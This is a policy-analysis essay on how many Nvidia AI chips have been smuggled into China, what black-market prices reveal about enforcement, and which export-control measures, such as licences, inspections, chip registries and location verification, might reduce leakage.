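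News also changes the estimates directly. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 after the Supermicro charges, because its analyst raised the lowest amount of smuggling they considered plausible.

The common source is *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), which described two ways to smuggle chips on a large scale. Shell companies could place many small orders with distributors, or a real cloud company could buy in bulk and send much of the stock to China. CNAS modelled the same two routes in a report that Grunewald co-wrote.

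The 2023 paper also forecast that smugglers would bring in about 5,500 chips in 2025, with a 95% range of 150 to 200,000, if they aimed for large quantities and governments took no new measures. Epoch AI's median for that year is 280,000 chips, about 50 times the forecast and above the top of the range. Grunewald and Aird had relied partly on a sense that smuggling large quantities is harder in practice than it looks. Their range was far too low, which is a reason to treat the later ranges with some caution too.

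CNAS had one piece of evidence that did not depend on a simulation. It used the stock that Chinese sellers claimed online to calculate that they held around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. A Chinese start-up founder estimated that year that the country had more than 100,000 H100s. Even if the sellers exaggerated, these figures make a total of a few thousand chips very hard to believe.

### Trade records and a newly reported network

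Customs records provide a check independent of indictments and dealers. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an Epoch AI analysis, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The other $3.2 billion of imports have no matching export record, which is consistent with smugglers falsifying only the Malaysian papers.

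If the whole gap were AI servers, it would represent about 130,000 H100e at $25,000 per H100, or about 180,000 at the Supermicro case's price of nearly $18,000 per H100e. The Supermicro price is lower because B200s offer more computing power per dollar. One route could thus account for between a fifth and a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate.

A gap in trade records can have a lawful cause. If a Malaysian factory sends a server to China through Singapore, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore while China records an import from Malaysia. Servers without AI chips also fall under the same customs heading. The gap is still better evidence than records that name the chips. C4ADS found only $13.4 million of restricted GPUs in such records, on routes through three countries, which is less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap.

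The largest new allegation came in November 2026, when The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang Enabled $7 Billion-Plus Nvidia* reported that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive unrelated to Jensen Huang, had helped arrange shipments of at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Grunewald says that the report relied on two people who know her and that the companies involved moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. Most were H100s and H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*, so the total is about 240,000 H100e, almost as much as all the cases on Epoch AI's list combined.

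It is unclear how many of these chips physically reached China. EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) says the network supplied either chips or access to their computing power, but notes that the broadcast it summarised did not establish how much of each. Some of the chips may also overlap with Megaspeed's purchases. But the missing Megaspeed chips seem to be mostly Blackwells, and this network dealt mostly in the older generation, so the overlap with those 50,000 is probably small.

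If half of the 240,000 chips reached China and were not on the earlier list, the number of credibly known chips rises from 153,000 to about 273,000 H100e. With a total of 660,000, the detection rate rises from 23% to 41%. The new report is therefore consistent with Epoch AI's median and mainly raises the low end of the estimate, because the total can't be smaller than the number of chips already known.

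### Why the counterfeit figure does not work

Customs stops perhaps 1% to 5% of counterfeits by value, but that rate is a poor guide for chips. If the roughly 300,000 H100e of alleged diversions were 1% of the total, the total would be about 30 million H100e, which is impossible.

300,000 ÷ 0.01 = 30 million H100e

Epoch AI says its median estimate of 660,000 H100e is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world total of about 22 million H100e.

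660,000 ÷ 0.03 = 22 million H100e

The number of chips smuggled can't exceed the number ever made. The 3% is rounded, so the true total could be a few million higher or lower. ChinaTalk uses 20 million, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) implies the same total by equating 1 million H100e with about 5% of it.

The real ceiling is much lower, because the 22 million includes chips that smugglers had little chance of buying. Google's and Amazon's own chips mostly stay with those companies, and ChinaTalk assumes none are in China. A 5% rate also fails, because it implies 6 million smuggled H100e. That is more than twice the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can use from all sources, including chips they rent abroad.

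A 1% detection rate gives an implausibly high total even if we discount the allegations. If only 153,000 of the alleged H100e are real, it implies that 15 million were smuggled, which is below the ceiling but still more than two-thirds of all the AI computing power in the world. The detection rate would have to be at least 5.5% for the smuggled total to be below ChinaTalk's 2.8 million.

A detection rate includes goods discovered after they arrive, so it can be much higher than an interception rate. Customs stopped at most 1.4% of the fake Cisco devices in the Aksoy case, but investigators later learned of about 61,310 others from his sales on Amazon. For that one seller, the interception rate was close to zero and the detection rate was close to 100%. The alleged diversions on Epoch AI's list were also discovered later, mostly after the chips had arrived, so estimating the total number of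 diverted chips from them requires a detection rate.

The interception rate for chips may be about as low as the rate for counterfeits. Malaysian customs announced two large seizures in 2026. In June, officers found 72 servers with AI chips, worth about $13 million and declared as computer parts, in a free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the other shipment, worth $12.2 million, was labelled as electric components. By comparison, the gap in the trade records averaged $1.6 billion a year in 2024 and 2025.

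$25.2 million ÷ $1.6 billion = 1.6%

This comparison is rough because the seizures and the gap come from different years, Malaysia may have made other seizures, and nobody has shown that the second shipment was going to China. But it shows that border officials can stop 1% or 2% of the chips while investigators eventually discover a quarter or more.

### A defensible range

The evidence supports a range of about 300,000 to 1.5 million H100e through 2025, with a middle value near Epoch AI's 660,000. This range is close to Epoch AI's own and relies on much of the same evidence, but the reasons for its low and high ends differ somewhat.

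The low end of the estimate should have been closer to 200,000 chips based on the April evidence alone. If half of the November report is true, the number of smuggled chips with credible evidence behind them rises to about 273,000, and some smuggling must still be unknown. For a reader who doesn't believe that report, 200,000 is still the better low end.

The high end assumes a 10% detection rate and counts only the April evidence. Including the November chips at the same rate would raise it to 2.7 million, but finding a network that large makes such a low rate less likely. An estimate of demand is also mild evidence against 1.5 million. Another ChinaTalk analyst estimated the computing power Chinese companies would need to train and run their AI models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk's figures for lawful purchases, Chinese-made chips and rented chips already add up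 to 2.4 million, which leaves about 400,000 for smuggling. The evidence is only mild because the figure for rented chips alone could be wrong by more than that.

The table converts the range into shares, using 22 million H100e for world supply. For China's total, it adds the smuggled chips to ChinaTalk's estimates of 460,000 H100e lawfully imported, 904,000 made in China and 1.03 million rented abroad.

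| Smuggled through 2025 | Share of world supply | Share of computing power inside China | Share including chips rented abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 H100e | 1.4% | 18% | 11% |
| 660,000 H100e | 3% | 33% | 22% |
| 1.5 million H100e | 7% | 52% | 39% |

In the table's middle case, about 3% of the world's AI chips, measured by computing power, were smuggled into China, where they supplied about a third of the AI computing power located in the country. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Their share in the middle case is 55%, a small difference given how uncertain the number of rented chips is.

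CNAS's figures for 2024 are much lower. It estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10% (range 1% to 40%) of the training capacity China acquired that year, and about 6% of the capacity for running finished models. CNAS counted only 2024, when China was still buying large numbers of H20s and few smugglers had B200s. Its second figure also accounts for the H20's fast memory, which H100e doesn't measure. Smuggled chips that make up a third of China's H100e therefore probably provide less than a third of its capacity to run finished models.

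A count of smuggled chips may also overstate how useful they are. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them, and it is unclear how well other engineers can repair one. ChinaTalk's totals do not subtract chips that have burned out.

Any share of world supply also needs a date, because supply grows so quickly. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts that growth at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the 22 million H100e of late 2025 would have been about 6.7 million a year earlier and 2 million a year before that, so manufacturers added about 4.7 million in 2024 and 15.3 million in 2025. The 159,000 smuggled H100e that Epoch AI estimates for 2024 were about 3.4% of that year's new supply, and the 480,000 for 2025 were about 3.1%. By these estimates, smuggling tripled, but its share of new supply barely changed. None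 of the three estimates covers 2026.

### What data would narrow the range

A public count of Megaspeed's GPUs would remove the largest doubt about the known cases. Liaw's trial in the Supermicro case may show how many of the $2.5 billion in servers went to China. Both would improve the figure for known cases but help little in estimating undetected ones.

A random check of chips sold to Southeast Asia would give an estimate without a detection rate. Suppose buyers there own 1 million controlled chips, and inspectors pick 1,000 serial numbers at random and ask to see each chip running. If they can't find 100 of them, between 80,000 and 120,000 of the million chips are very likely missing, though some of those might be in storage or lawfully resold. The inspectors would have to read the serial numbers from the electronics, not from stickers. CNAS recommends software that would let owners prove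 a chip is not in China, which would produce similar data for every chip instead of a sample.

Investigators could also measure the detection rate. Selling the chips is legal in China, so they could buy some there, or collect serial numbers from sellers' photographs, and Nvidia could look up who first bought each chip. If 50 of 200 chips traced back to buyers named in known cases, the detection rate would be about 25%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. At 19% to 31%, the April figure of 153,000 known chips would imply a total of about 490,000 to 810,000 H100e, a far narrower range than any of the three groups could give.

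The sample would be biased, because chips on the open market are not typical of smuggled chips. A large company that smuggles chips for its own use does not advertise them, and a careful dealer hides the serial numbers. If investigators also find careful smugglers less often, the measured detection rate would be too high and the estimated total too low.

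## Can enforcement work when most smuggled goods get through?

Even if border officers stop only 1% or 2% of smuggled chips, a ban can still limit the trade by making the chips more expensive, so that buyers get fewer of them for the same money. The drug policy researchers Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman worked out this idea for cocaine and heroin in 1986. They argued that because dealers are in business to make money, they pass the costs of enforcement on to customers, so enforcement works much like a tax.

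### Seizures as a tax

Suppose a smuggler buys 100 servers with eight B300 chips each for $550,000 apiece, which was roughly the American price in April 2026. If customs seizes ten of them, the other 90 have to pay for all 100, so the smuggler must charge at least $611,000 for each. In general, if a server costs *c* and officers take a share *q* of them, the break-even price is:

*c* ÷ (1 − *q*)

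| Share seized | Break-even price as a multiple of cost | For a $550,000 server |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.015 | $558,000 |
| 10% | 1.11 | $611,000 |
| 33% | 1.49 | $821,000 |

The smuggler also has to pay for concealment and middlemen, and for people willing to risk prison.

Seizures add little to the cost of selling counterfeits. If customs stops 1% to 5% of fakes, sellers need to charge only about 1% to 5% more to make up the loss. That helps explain why Onur Aksoy kept importing fake Cisco equipment despite about 180 seizures.

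Seizures are a modest part of the cost even for cocaine. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) attributes 8% to 11% of cocaine's 1990 retail price in the United States to seizures of drugs and other assets. Compensation for the risk of prison made up 24%, and for the risk of violence 33%. Growing and refining the drug made up about 1%.

Tougher enforcement has not reliably raised drug prices. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that an American cocaine seller's risk of prison was probably more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985, yet cocaine cost only a quarter as much. In *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, Pollack and Reuter (2014) found little evidence that more arrests, imprisonment or seizures raise prices, even at the level of the trade that police target. The studies are few and have serious problems, so they could have missed a real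 effect.

Prohibition itself raises prices a lot. Sending a kilogram of lawful goods by courier from Bogotá to Miami cost less than $50, while the price of a kilogram of cocaine rose by about $13,500 on the same trip. Caulkins and Reuter conclude that a ban with modest enforcement gets most of the benefit. They also think enforcement is better at preventing a mass market than at shrinking an existing one. China already had dozens of dealers in banned chips by 2024, which is a bad sign for enforcement there.

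But chips differ from cocaine in two ways that help enforcement. A trafficker can replace a kilogram seized in Colombia for about 1% of its street price, while a smuggler who loses a B300 server has to buy another at close to the American price. When the police shut down a coca farmer, another can take over, but nobody else can make Nvidia's chips.

### What Chinese buyers have paid

For the H100 generation, the best figures come from three large deals on Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases. Buyers paid $103 million for about 2,000 chips, $120 million for 2,400 and more than $230 million for 4,800, or around $50,000 a chip in each deal. That is twice the $25,000 that Epoch AI generally uses as the maker's price of an H100. For the largest deal, though, Epoch AI put the maker's price at $37,500, so the premium was only about 28%.

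Newer chips come in servers of eight, and reporters have tracked their prices more closely. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that a B200 server sold for about 50% more in China than in the United States (*Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*). Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) reported B300 prices for Reuters.

| Date | Server (eight chips) | Price in China | US price | Premium |
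|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | B200 | Over 4 million yuan | About 2.2 million yuan (implied) | About 85% |
| July 2025 | B200 | 3 to 3.5 million yuan | About 2.2 million yuan (implied) | 50% |
| Late 2025 | B300 | 4 million yuan ($586,000) | $500,000 | 17% |
| April 2026 | B300 | 7 million yuan ($1.02 million) | $550,000 | 86% |
| Later in 2026 | B300 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $400,000 to $550,000 | 100% to 175% |
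| November 2026 | B300 | Up to $3.4 million | Not given | 400% to 500% |

Reporters disagree about the American price. Thubron, in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, puts it at around $400,000 for Nvidia's own version of the machine. At that price, the premium in late 2025 would have been about 46% instead of 17%.

The November figure, from Ferreira (2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, is probably an extreme asking price. In April, a B300 server rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month in China. At that rent, a buyer who paid 7 million yuan would recover the price in about three years, but one who paid $3.4 million would need about ten. Few owners would expect a chip to earn that rent for a decade, so either rents have risen several-fold since April or few servers sell for $3.4 million.

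### Why seizures cannot explain the premium

Rearranging the formula shows that officers would have to seize a third of servers to justify a 50% premium, and half to justify a 100% premium. The Malaysian seizures of 2026 imply a rate of roughly 1.6%, which would add less than 2% to the price.

Freight and fake labels also cost little for a server worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The more servers smugglers move, the less their compensation for the risk of prison adds to the cost of each one. If five organisers each want $2 million to take the risk and they move 500 servers, that adds $20,000 per server, or less than 4% of the cost. If they move only ten, it adds $1 million. Caulkins and Reuter give the same explanation for the high earnings at the bottom of the drug trade, where a street dealer spreads the risk over far fewer grams than an importer does.

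Middlemen can add more to the price. The *Financial Times* found that Gate of the Era, a large dealer, sold some servers directly and others through secondary distributors. If three traders in a row each add 10%, the price rises by about a third.

The rest of the markup mostly reflects scarcity. In late 2025, smugglers were willing to deliver B300 servers for a premium of 17%, or 46% over the lower American price, so that premium must have covered seizures, freight, middlemen, legal risk and some profit. By April the price in China had risen by 75%. Some of that may be extra pay for risk after prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder in March, but the cost of moving a crate cannot have changed much. Buyers were bidding for a limited number of servers. In 2025, by contrast, the B200 price fell after hundreds of servers arrived at once.

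Pan and colleagues' four industry sources blamed the crackdown on smuggling for the shortage. Sellers of scarce goods have an interest in saying that supply is shrinking, and demand was also growing. Chinese AI models handled 32% of the world's AI text processing in March 2026, up from 5% a year earlier, according to the bank Morgan Stanley. But extra demand alone should not keep the premium high for long, because smugglers who could still buy as many servers as they liked for $550,000 would bring in more and undercut one another. The high price therefore suggests that they were having trouble getting servers.

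*China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) attributes higher black-market prices partly to American enforcement and partly to a Chinese customs freeze on chips that Washington had approved. By June, five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, and some buyers were adapting gaming cards for AI work.

The smugglers who remain also profit from high prices. The gap between the American and Chinese prices of a B300 server grew from about $86,000 in late 2025 to $475,000 in April 2026. At the April price, a smuggler could lose 46% of the servers and still cover the cost of buying all of them. The trade's total revenue would fall only if smugglers sold at least 43% fewer servers than before.

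Profits like these should attract new smugglers, who would push prices back down. No spike in the American cocaine price since 1981 has lasted more than a few quarters. Chip prices were still high in November, eight months after the Supermicro charges, but that is too soon to tell whether the crackdown has had a lasting effect.

### What else buyers give up

A smuggled server is also worth less than a lawful one. Nvidia told Reuters that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. Digitimes reports that some Chinese dealers offer their own testing and after-sales support, and GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent repair shops that salvage parts from dead circuit boards of banned GPUs. These services may be good enough for a company with ten servers, but less so for one that trains a model on thousands of chips at once.

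Smuggled chips are also hard to buy in large quantities. Many of the dealers that reporters interviewed in 2024 had only dozens of chips a month. Deals for thousands exist, but a buyer cannot count on the next batch arriving on time or matching the last. By contrast, a lawful buyer can plan a data centre around a delivery schedule.

Pan and colleagues report that many Chinese technology companies avoid putting Nvidia hardware on their own books, in case the United States imposes sanctions on them. Some smuggled chips still reach large users. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* describes B300s at one of the country's biggest telecoms operators.

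### Renting chips abroad

For years, Chinese companies had a lawful alternative to smuggling banned chips. They could rent time on the chips in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia, as long as they were not on a sanctions list and did not put the chips to a forbidden use, as Epoch AI noted in April 2026. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies rented more computing power abroad than smugglers had brought into China.

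Renting chips abroad avoids most of the drawbacks of smuggling them. The renter risks no seizure, the chips keep their warranty, and the data centre's owner handles repairs. But the renter has to send its data abroad and depend on a foreign owner, whom the US government can order to stop renting to it. Companies that do secret work, such as military contractors, therefore have the most reason to pay extra for a chip in China.

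Lawful rental probably held down the price of smuggled chips, since a company that could rent the same computing power had no reason to buy chips at several times the American price. According to *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026), sellers were offering thousands of B300s within a week of the new licence requirement for large rentals in November 2026. Two people in the market said the chips had been meant for data centres serving Chinese customers. Asian data centres were also trying to rent spare capacity to Americans, and rental prices dipped.

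This could increase smuggling. Chinese companies that can no longer rent will want more chips at home, while chips just outside China are getting cheaper. Nvidia's checks on its own customers may not catch a resale between two other companies. But Nvidia has reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, which leaves fewer to divert in future.

The US government can cut off access to rented chips later, but it cannot recall a server smuggled into Shenzhen. A Chinese developer can train the same model on either, though, and Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, treated remote access and smuggling as parts of one problem in a December hearing. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott's concern about Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

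### Do the controls still work?

Those who think smuggling badly undermines the controls can point to its scale. By Epoch AI's middle estimate, smugglers had brought in about as much computing power by the end of 2025 as xAI, a leading American AI company, had. The chips also go to the highest bidders, who are probably the developers best able to use them. Nearly all the notable Chinese models that CNAS counted were trained on foreign chips.

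The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) adds that, besides smuggling chips, China buys large numbers of them lawfully and uses fraud to extract capabilities from American AI models. The committee still concluded that the United States and its allies hold the chokepoints that will decide how far China's AI can go, and it called for stronger laws. It therefore argues that the controls leak too much, not that they are useless.

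The case for keeping the controls despite the leaks depends on comparing the chips China has with those it would have had without controls. In April 2026, $1 billion bought about 1,800 B300 servers in the United States but fewer than 1,000 in China. BIS also received requests to sell 3.4 million chips to China. Some of these requests were probably padded and others covered weaker chips, but together they suggest that open sales would far exceed what smugglers have delivered. Semafor took the doubling of B300 prices as a sign of harm to China's technology industry.

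This argument is strong for projects that need tens of thousands of chips but weak for small ones. A military laboratory that needs 100 chips can easily pay double, so no plausible amount of enforcement would price it out. If the aim is to keep every advanced chip out of Chinese weapons research, the controls have failed. They have done better at making it expensive for China to build as much AI computing power as the United States.

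Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes a different objection. In May 2025 he called export control "a failure" and said it had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). On this view, the controls gave Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won from Nvidia in open competition, and sales to those customers fund the next generation of Chinese chips. Huang has also argued that China's abundant green energy would let its companies use larger numbers of less efficient chips instead. Semafor reported in April 2026 that some of China's biggest technology companies were rushing to get Huawei's chips after a new AI model suggested how well they could perform.

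Nvidia has an interest in this argument because it sells the chips, but the risk it describes is real. It is less clear how much of the shift the controls caused. The House committee says Beijing wants control of every layer of the AI industry, and the Chinese government urged companies to avoid the H20 even when Washington allowed its sale. Beijing might have pushed Nvidia out anyway, though perhaps more slowly.

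The prices are also evidence against the claim that Chinese chips can already replace Nvidia's. If they could, few buyers would have paid 86% more for a B300 with no warranty. Pan and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 55% in April 2026, slightly above Huang's figure from a year earlier, although the two figures may measure different things.

Stricter enforcement would strengthen Huang's objection. Every smuggled B300 means one less sale for Huawei, so a complete halt to smuggling would hurt Chinese AI developers now and help Chinese chipmakers later. Whether that is a good trade for the United States depends on how soon Chinese factories can make comparable chips in large numbers and how much the next few years of AI development matter.

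### How Nvidia's account of smuggling changed

Nvidia's view of the controls is less credible because its account of smuggling has changed so much. On 17 May 2025 Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (2025). Fortune quotes his reasoning that Nvidia's largest system weighs nearly two tons and would not fit in a pocket or backpack.

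But smugglers were moving much smaller servers. The *Financial Times* described a packaged B200 server as about the size of a large suitcase and close to 150 kilograms. It also reported that these servers first became available in China in large quantities in mid-May 2025, around the time of the alleged Supermicro shipments.

Nvidia later stopped denying that smuggling happened and began to play it down. After B300s were found in China Telecom's network, the company called smuggling "a drop in the bucket". That is nearly defensible for smuggled chips' share of world supply (about 3%), but not for their share of the computing power in China (about a third). In April 2026 Nvidia told Reuters that the enforcement mechanisms were "rigorous and effective".

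Huang conceded more in December 2026. Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026) reports that after 11 hours of questioning in Congress he admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of smuggling after long denials.

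Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed the law and had never knowingly diverted chips. He said the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", in a supply chain too complicated for Nvidia to track. The known cases partly support him, since most of the alleged diversions began after a server maker or distributor had sold the goods. But Nvidia also sold directly to Megaspeed.

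According to NPR, Huang testified that he learned in 2024 of the government's investigation into Megaspeed. An investigation does not prove smuggling, but he did not mention it when he told reporters in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month after that statement because, Huang said, Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". According to The Korea Times, Huang also admitted that he had not told Nvidia's board or the government about his relationship with Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive.

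His testimony confirms that Nvidia accepts that smuggling happens, but he did not say how many chips are smuggled. The company's general counsel had given lawmakers a contradictory account the day before. A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials had told the company about Megaspeed.

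## Which measures would reduce leakage?

Prices in China suggest that smugglers are finding it harder to get servers, but they don't show which measure caused this or which would help most next. The United States has several measures in force or in preparation, covering stages from the first order to the finished data centre. Nobody has measured how any of them affects chip smuggling, so most of the evidence comes from other trades.

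### Licences for the countries on the route

Until November 2026, a Malaysian-owned company could order hundreds of B300 servers without BIS hearing of it. Since 19 November, sellers have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Before anything ships, the buyer has to explain its plans, and BIS can send an officer to check whether the buyer has a building with enough electricity.

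The requirement also covers sales within each of the five countries. Suppose a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur resells 50 servers to a local trading firm. Before the rule, investigators would have had to show that the cloud company knew the servers were going on to China. Now the unlicensed resale is itself a violation, which is much easier to prove.

American agents still cannot open crates in Malaysia, so the rule also puts pressure on governments. BIS threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required its own permit for exports of high-performance American AI chips, which gives its customs officers a reason to stop such shipments.

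The closest parallel is the ban on selling electronics to Russia, after which suppliers in other countries replaced much of the lost trade. Chip smugglers could likewise move somewhere outside the five listed countries, such as Taiwan or India, since chips have already passed through both. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, but would probably do so only after the smugglers had moved.

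Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States do not need the new licence if the seller reports the sale. This lets BIS concentrate on riskier buyers. But Hao Global and Janford Realtor were American companies, and the United States no longer collects the names of most companies' owners. A smuggler could register a company in Delaware, open an office in Malaysia and claim the exemption, so BIS will have to check who controls the buyers named in those reports.

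The rule's limit on renting to Chinese companies, about 760 H100s, leaves a similar gap. Morrison Foerster explains that it applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones that work as a unit. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, 7,000 in all, without any operator exceeding the limit. These chips would work well for running finished models, since each site can answer its own users, but would be of little use for training one large model, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly.

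An operator that bought chips for other customers needs a licence if it later rents a significant volume to Chinese companies. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS published no country-by-country evidence for its choice of countries and did not show that more licensing would work better than enforcing the old rules. Public evidence supports including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which all appear in the court cases. There is much less evidence for including Indonesia and Brazil, although BIS may have been trying to anticipate where smugglers would go next.

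Honest buyers face delays either way. Garekar (2026) warns in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could end the region's data centre boom. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* that Singapore's government said it does not condone companies using their links with the country to get round foreign laws. Its ministries were still studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

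### More inspectors, and better inspections

Licences for five more countries mean more work for a small agency. Congress gave BIS about $191 million for fiscal 2025 and $235 million for 2026. The 2026 budget is less than half the value of the servers that allegedly left through the Supermicro scheme in a few weeks. BIS keeps only about a dozen export control officers abroad, and Grunewald and Aird noted in 2023 that one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS completed about 1,500 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal 2023, across all types of controlled goods.

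Congress also wants to know how BIS has used these resources. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) announced that Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, had formally demanded information about the administration's "failure to enforce" the chip controls.

Evidence from other trades gives little reason to expect extra border officers to reduce leakage much. Teams that American customs sent to ports where counterfeits were likely to arrive found many more of them, but nobody showed that fewer fakes reached the shops, and tougher drug enforcement has not reliably raised drug prices. End-use checks differ because the officer goes to a known address with a list of serial numbers.

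Such a check can be quick if the officer chooses which servers to see. Suppose a company bought 2,000 servers and secretly sent 500 of them to China. The officer picks 20 serial numbers at random and asks to see those machines running.

1 − 0.75²⁰ = 0.997

The officer has a 99.7% chance of picking at least one missing server. If only 200 were missing, the chance would be 88%. Dummies like those in the Supermicro case would fail such a test. A visit at short notice would leave less time to swap stickers.

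If an officer abroad costs $500,000 a year, ten more would cost about as much each year as nine B300 servers. Getting access is harder, because host governments and buyers can both refuse it. The new licences give BIS some leverage, since it can require buyers to consent to short-notice visits and refuse the next application from a buyer who turns inspectors away.

### Tracking each item

A list of serial numbers helps inspectors only if it is accurate, and medicine regulators have the most experience of keeping such lists. Under a 2013 American law, each pack of prescription medicine carries a unique number in a barcode, and each company that sells it on must pass along a record of the sale. Regulators phased in electronic records slowly, and small pharmacies were due to join in November 2026.

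The EU's system, in force since February 2019, relies on a check at the end of the supply chain. The manufacturer uploads each pack's number to a database, and the pharmacist scans the pack before handing it over. The database then marks the number as used, so scanning a second pack with the same number sets off an alert.

In October 2023 the European Medicines Agency reported that fake pens of the diabetes drug Ozempic had come from wholesalers in Germany and Austria. The counterfeiters had copied serial numbers from genuine packs, as Onur Aksoy's suppliers did with Cisco equipment. But when traders scanned the fake packs, the database showed the numbers as inactive.

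Paper records protected American patients less well. The drug company Gilead said in January 2022 that distributors had sold pharmacies more than 85,000 fake or tampered bottles of its HIV medicines. The bottles came with forged documents tracing them back to Gilead.

These cases show how serial numbers can expose a fake, but they don't show how many fakes the systems have kept out. Licensed pharmacies in rich countries had few fakes before the systems were introduced, so a drop would be hard to detect.

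The results for tobacco are less encouraging. Since May 2019, every pack of cigarettes made for sale in the EU has carried a unique code, which traders scan at each step before the pack reaches the shop. KPMG, an accountancy firm, estimated in work paid for by Philip Morris International that illicit cigarettes made up about 8% of EU consumption in 2019 and about 9% in 2024. The cigarette industry has an interest in these figures, but they are consistent with the growth of illegal factories, whose products never enter the tracking system.

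AI chips aren't made in illegal factories, which should make them easier to track. But nobody in China has to scan a smuggled server, so a registry could follow a chip only to its last cooperative owner. It could still show, for example, that a Thai company had bought 500 servers, had registered no resale and could not present them for inspection. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends a central chip registry of this kind.

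Such a register would need numbers that nobody can peel off, unlike those on the stickers in the Supermicro case. Nvidia's recent data centre chips leave the factory with a secret cryptographic key inside. An inspector's computer can send the chip a random number, and the chip uses the key to produce a reply. No other device could produce that reply, so a dummy with a genuine sticker would fail the check.

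American investigators have also hidden tracking devices in selected shipments that they were already investigating, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. The devices can help prove where a consignment went, but a crew that repacks the goods may find them, and investigators need a suspect before they can use one.

### Chips that prove where they are

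A chip with a secret key can also give evidence of its location. This method, called location verification, uses landmarks, which are trusted computers at known places.

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows for at most about 100 kilometres of distance.

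maximum distance = 100 km × delay in milliseconds

Suppose a server is meant to be in the Malaysian state of Johor, and a landmark in Singapore gets its reply in 2 milliseconds. The server is then within 200 kilometres of the landmark. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, and 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

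A late reply makes a chip seem farther away than it is. A chip in Johor on a congested network can therefore look as if it were in Shenzhen, but a chip in Shenzhen cannot reply early enough to look as if it were in Johor. For this reason, IAPS considers the method much harder to fool than GPS, though less precise.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That corresponds to a timing error of about a third of a millisecond. This is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to show which warehouse holds the server. Location also doesn't show who is using a chip, so a server in Johor would pass even if a company in Shanghai used it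 all day.

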